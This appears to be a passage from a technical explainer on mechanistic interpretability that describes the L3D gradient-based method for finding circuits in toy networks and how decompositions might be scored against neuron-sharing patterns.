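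Researchers can test a method on weights that circuits share in simpler toy networks, where they choose the function the network is trained to compute but not the circuit that computes it. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) uses such networks to test a method called L3D. Like parameter decomposition methods, L3D looks for directions in the space of all weights, but it finds them using gradients instead of splitting the weights themselves.

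If an input doesn't use a circuit, slightly changing that circuit's weights shouldn't affect the output. The gradient for that input then has no component along those changes. Inputs that use the same circuit should have gradients in similar directions, and L3D looks for a small set of directions that can describe them:

1. For each input $x_i$, it picks another input at random and uses the network's output on it, $y_r$, as a reference.
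2. It measures the difference $D$ between the output on $x_i$ and the reference, and computes the gradient at the trained weights $W_0$:

$$g_i=\nabla_W D\big(f(x_i,W),\,y_r\big)\Big|_{W=W_0}$$

3. A learned matrix $V_{\text{in}}$ turns this gradient into one number per candidate circuit, which Chrisman and colleagues call a subnetwork.
4. L3D keeps only the largest of these numbers, typically 10% across a batch, and a second matrix $V_{\text{out}}$ uses them to reconstruct the gradient.
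5. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the reconstruction error.

Each column of $V_{\text{out}}$ is a subnetwork, a direction for changing the weights. L3D limits the subnetworks to low rank to keep the computation manageable. Unlike the parts in parameter decomposition, the subnetworks don't have to add up to the original weights. They show which weight changes would affect the model's output on a given input, but they don't divide the existing weights into mechanisms.

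### Ten circuits through five hidden units

Chrisman and colleagues say that circuits are in superposition if they share weights, or more generally if their directions in weight space are not perpendicular. To create such circuits, they trained a network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 10 outputs to compute $AX$, where the entries of $A$ are random numbers between 0 and 3. Few inputs are active at a time.

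The natural circuits are the contributions of each of the ten inputs. Each input has its own weights into the hidden units, but all the inputs share the weights from the hidden units to the outputs, so the circuits overlap in the second weight matrix.

L3D, with ten rank-one subnetworks, found one subnetwork for each input and reconstructed the gradients with an error of 6.4%. Chrisman and colleagues then multiplied the weights along each subnetwork's main path from input to output. The products agreed well with the entries of $A$, with an $r^2$ of 0.92.

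L3D may not cause all of the remaining disagreement. A random 10 × 10 matrix normally has rank 10, but five hidden units can only implement a matrix of rank at most 5 before the final ReLU. The trained network therefore can't compute $AX$ exactly, and even a perfect description of it would differ from $A$. Comparing L3D's results with the network's own weights would have separated the two sources of error.

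The hidden units in this network are also linear, because the only nonlinearity is at the output. The experiment therefore tests whether L3D can separate circuits that share weights, but not whether it can separate circuits that share nonlinear neurons, as circuits in an MLP block might. Two other toy networks pose different difficulties.

In one test model, 30 inputs came in six groups of five, and the inputs in a group were always active together. L3D could use up to eight subnetworks, but it used one for each group and left two unused. Each circuit should have rank 5, yet rank-1 subnetworks reconstructed the gradients almost as well as rank-5 ones, so a low reconstruction error wasn't enough to determine a circuit's rank.

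In the other, a network with four nonlinear hidden layers had to square each of five inputs. L3D again found a subnetwork for each input, but with an error of 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to the 10% limit, which allows an average of only half a subnetwork per input when there are five subnetworks. With only three subnetworks, L3D found circuits for three of the inputs. With ten or fifteen, the error fell and each subnetwork still corresponded to one input, so L3D apparently split some circuits into several pieces.

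These results show that L3D can identify boundaries between simple circuits even when they share weights. The combined transformers would be a harder test, because their circuits would pass through a nonlinear block with other components around it. If those models also have very small gradients, as the InterpBench models do, L3D might again fail because of how the models were trained. Chrisman and colleagues applied L3D to a small language model, but only to one attention layer, where the error was 40% and the correct circuits were unknown.

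### Scoring a decomposition against a sharing pattern

If researchers knew which neurons each circuit used, they could compare a decomposition with how the circuits share neurons. The following example is an illustration, not an established benchmark.

Suppose circuits A, B and C use neurons {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} of a ReLU block with zero biases. Each circuit supplies its own input, which is 1 when the circuit runs and 0 otherwise. The input matrix could be

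$$W_{\text{in}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

with a column for each circuit and a row for each neuron. The matrix also serves as the sharing pattern, because an entry is 1 exactly where a circuit uses a neuron.

We can keep this matrix as one part, split it into its four rows, or split it into its three columns, leaving the output matrix whole each time. The parts correspond to the whole MLP, single neurons, or circuits, respectively, and always add up to $W_{\text{in}}$. To compare a split with the sharing pattern, we count a neuron as used by a circuit if any part the circuit needs has a nonzero weight into that neuron.

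| Parts | Error with only the needed parts | Parts needed when one circuit runs | Correct entries, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Single neurons | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Circuits | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Reconstruction doesn't distinguish the three splits. The whole MLP and the circuits need equally few parts, and fewer than the neurons. The sharing pattern excludes the whole MLP, which wrongly implies that A and C share all four neurons, but it doesn't distinguish neurons from circuits. Selecting the circuits therefore requires both the number of parts and the sharing pattern.

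That combination also depends on how many circuits run at once. If A and C run together, explaining the output still takes one part when the whole MLP is the unit, but two when the units are circuits and four when they are neurons. The whole MLP would then score best on part count alone, so a practical score should also reward simple parts, as parameter decomposition does.

Counting correct entries can be misleading in larger networks too. If each circuit uses 5 of 50 neurons, a method that assigns no neurons to any circuit gets 90% of the entries right. Jaccard overlap avoids this by giving that empty answer a score of 0. Assigning the whole MLP to every circuit scores 0.1.

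### One mechanism in neuron 2, or two

As in the earlier example with three neurons, knowing that A and B share neuron 2 doesn't tell us whether they use it for the same thing. Suppose its output column is (1, 1), and a later layer reads a number from it for each circuit. Here are two possible networks:

| | A reads along | B reads along | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared message | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 1 | 1 |
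| Two packed messages | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Both networks have the same sharing pattern, and removing the whole neuron has the same effect in both.

Removing only part of the neuron's output distinguishes the two networks. If we change the column from (1, 1) to (1, 0), A and B each get ½ in the network with one shared message. In the network with two packed messages, A still gets 1 but B gets 0.

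The best decomposition differs between the two cases. We would want to keep row 2 of the input matrix in one piece when there is one shared message, as the split into neurons does, and to separate A's weight from B's when there are two packed messages, as the split into circuits does. But both splits match the sharing pattern perfectly, and the count of needed parts favors the circuits in both cases. A benchmark with only these measures would reward a method for splitting a mechanism it should have kept whole.

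The directions that later layers read are not enough either. A neuron might detect the same property for circuits A and B, such as "more open than closed brackets", and send the result to two different places. The detection would then be one mechanism even though A and B read different parts of the output. A more informative table would list, for each circuit that uses a neuron, the variable the neuron carries and the direction along which later layers read it. Some cases would still be intermediate, such as when A reads along (1, 0) and B along (½, ½), so that they share only part of what they read.

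The programs behind the combined transformers already specify the variables, so researchers could try to extend SIIT from blocks to neurons. The strictness term would then have to depend on the task, because patching neuron 3 shouldn't affect the answer while A runs but should change it as B's program predicts while B runs. To train the model to use one shared variable, researchers could also patch neuron 2's activation from a run of A into a run of B and require the answer that B's program gives for that value.

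This last requirement wouldn't be enough by itself. If neuron 2 is either on or off in both tasks, B's circuit will respond to the patched value regardless of what it represented in A. The researchers would also have to constrain what later layers read, or check it after training. The hand-built packed networks avoid this problem, but their weights don't come from training.
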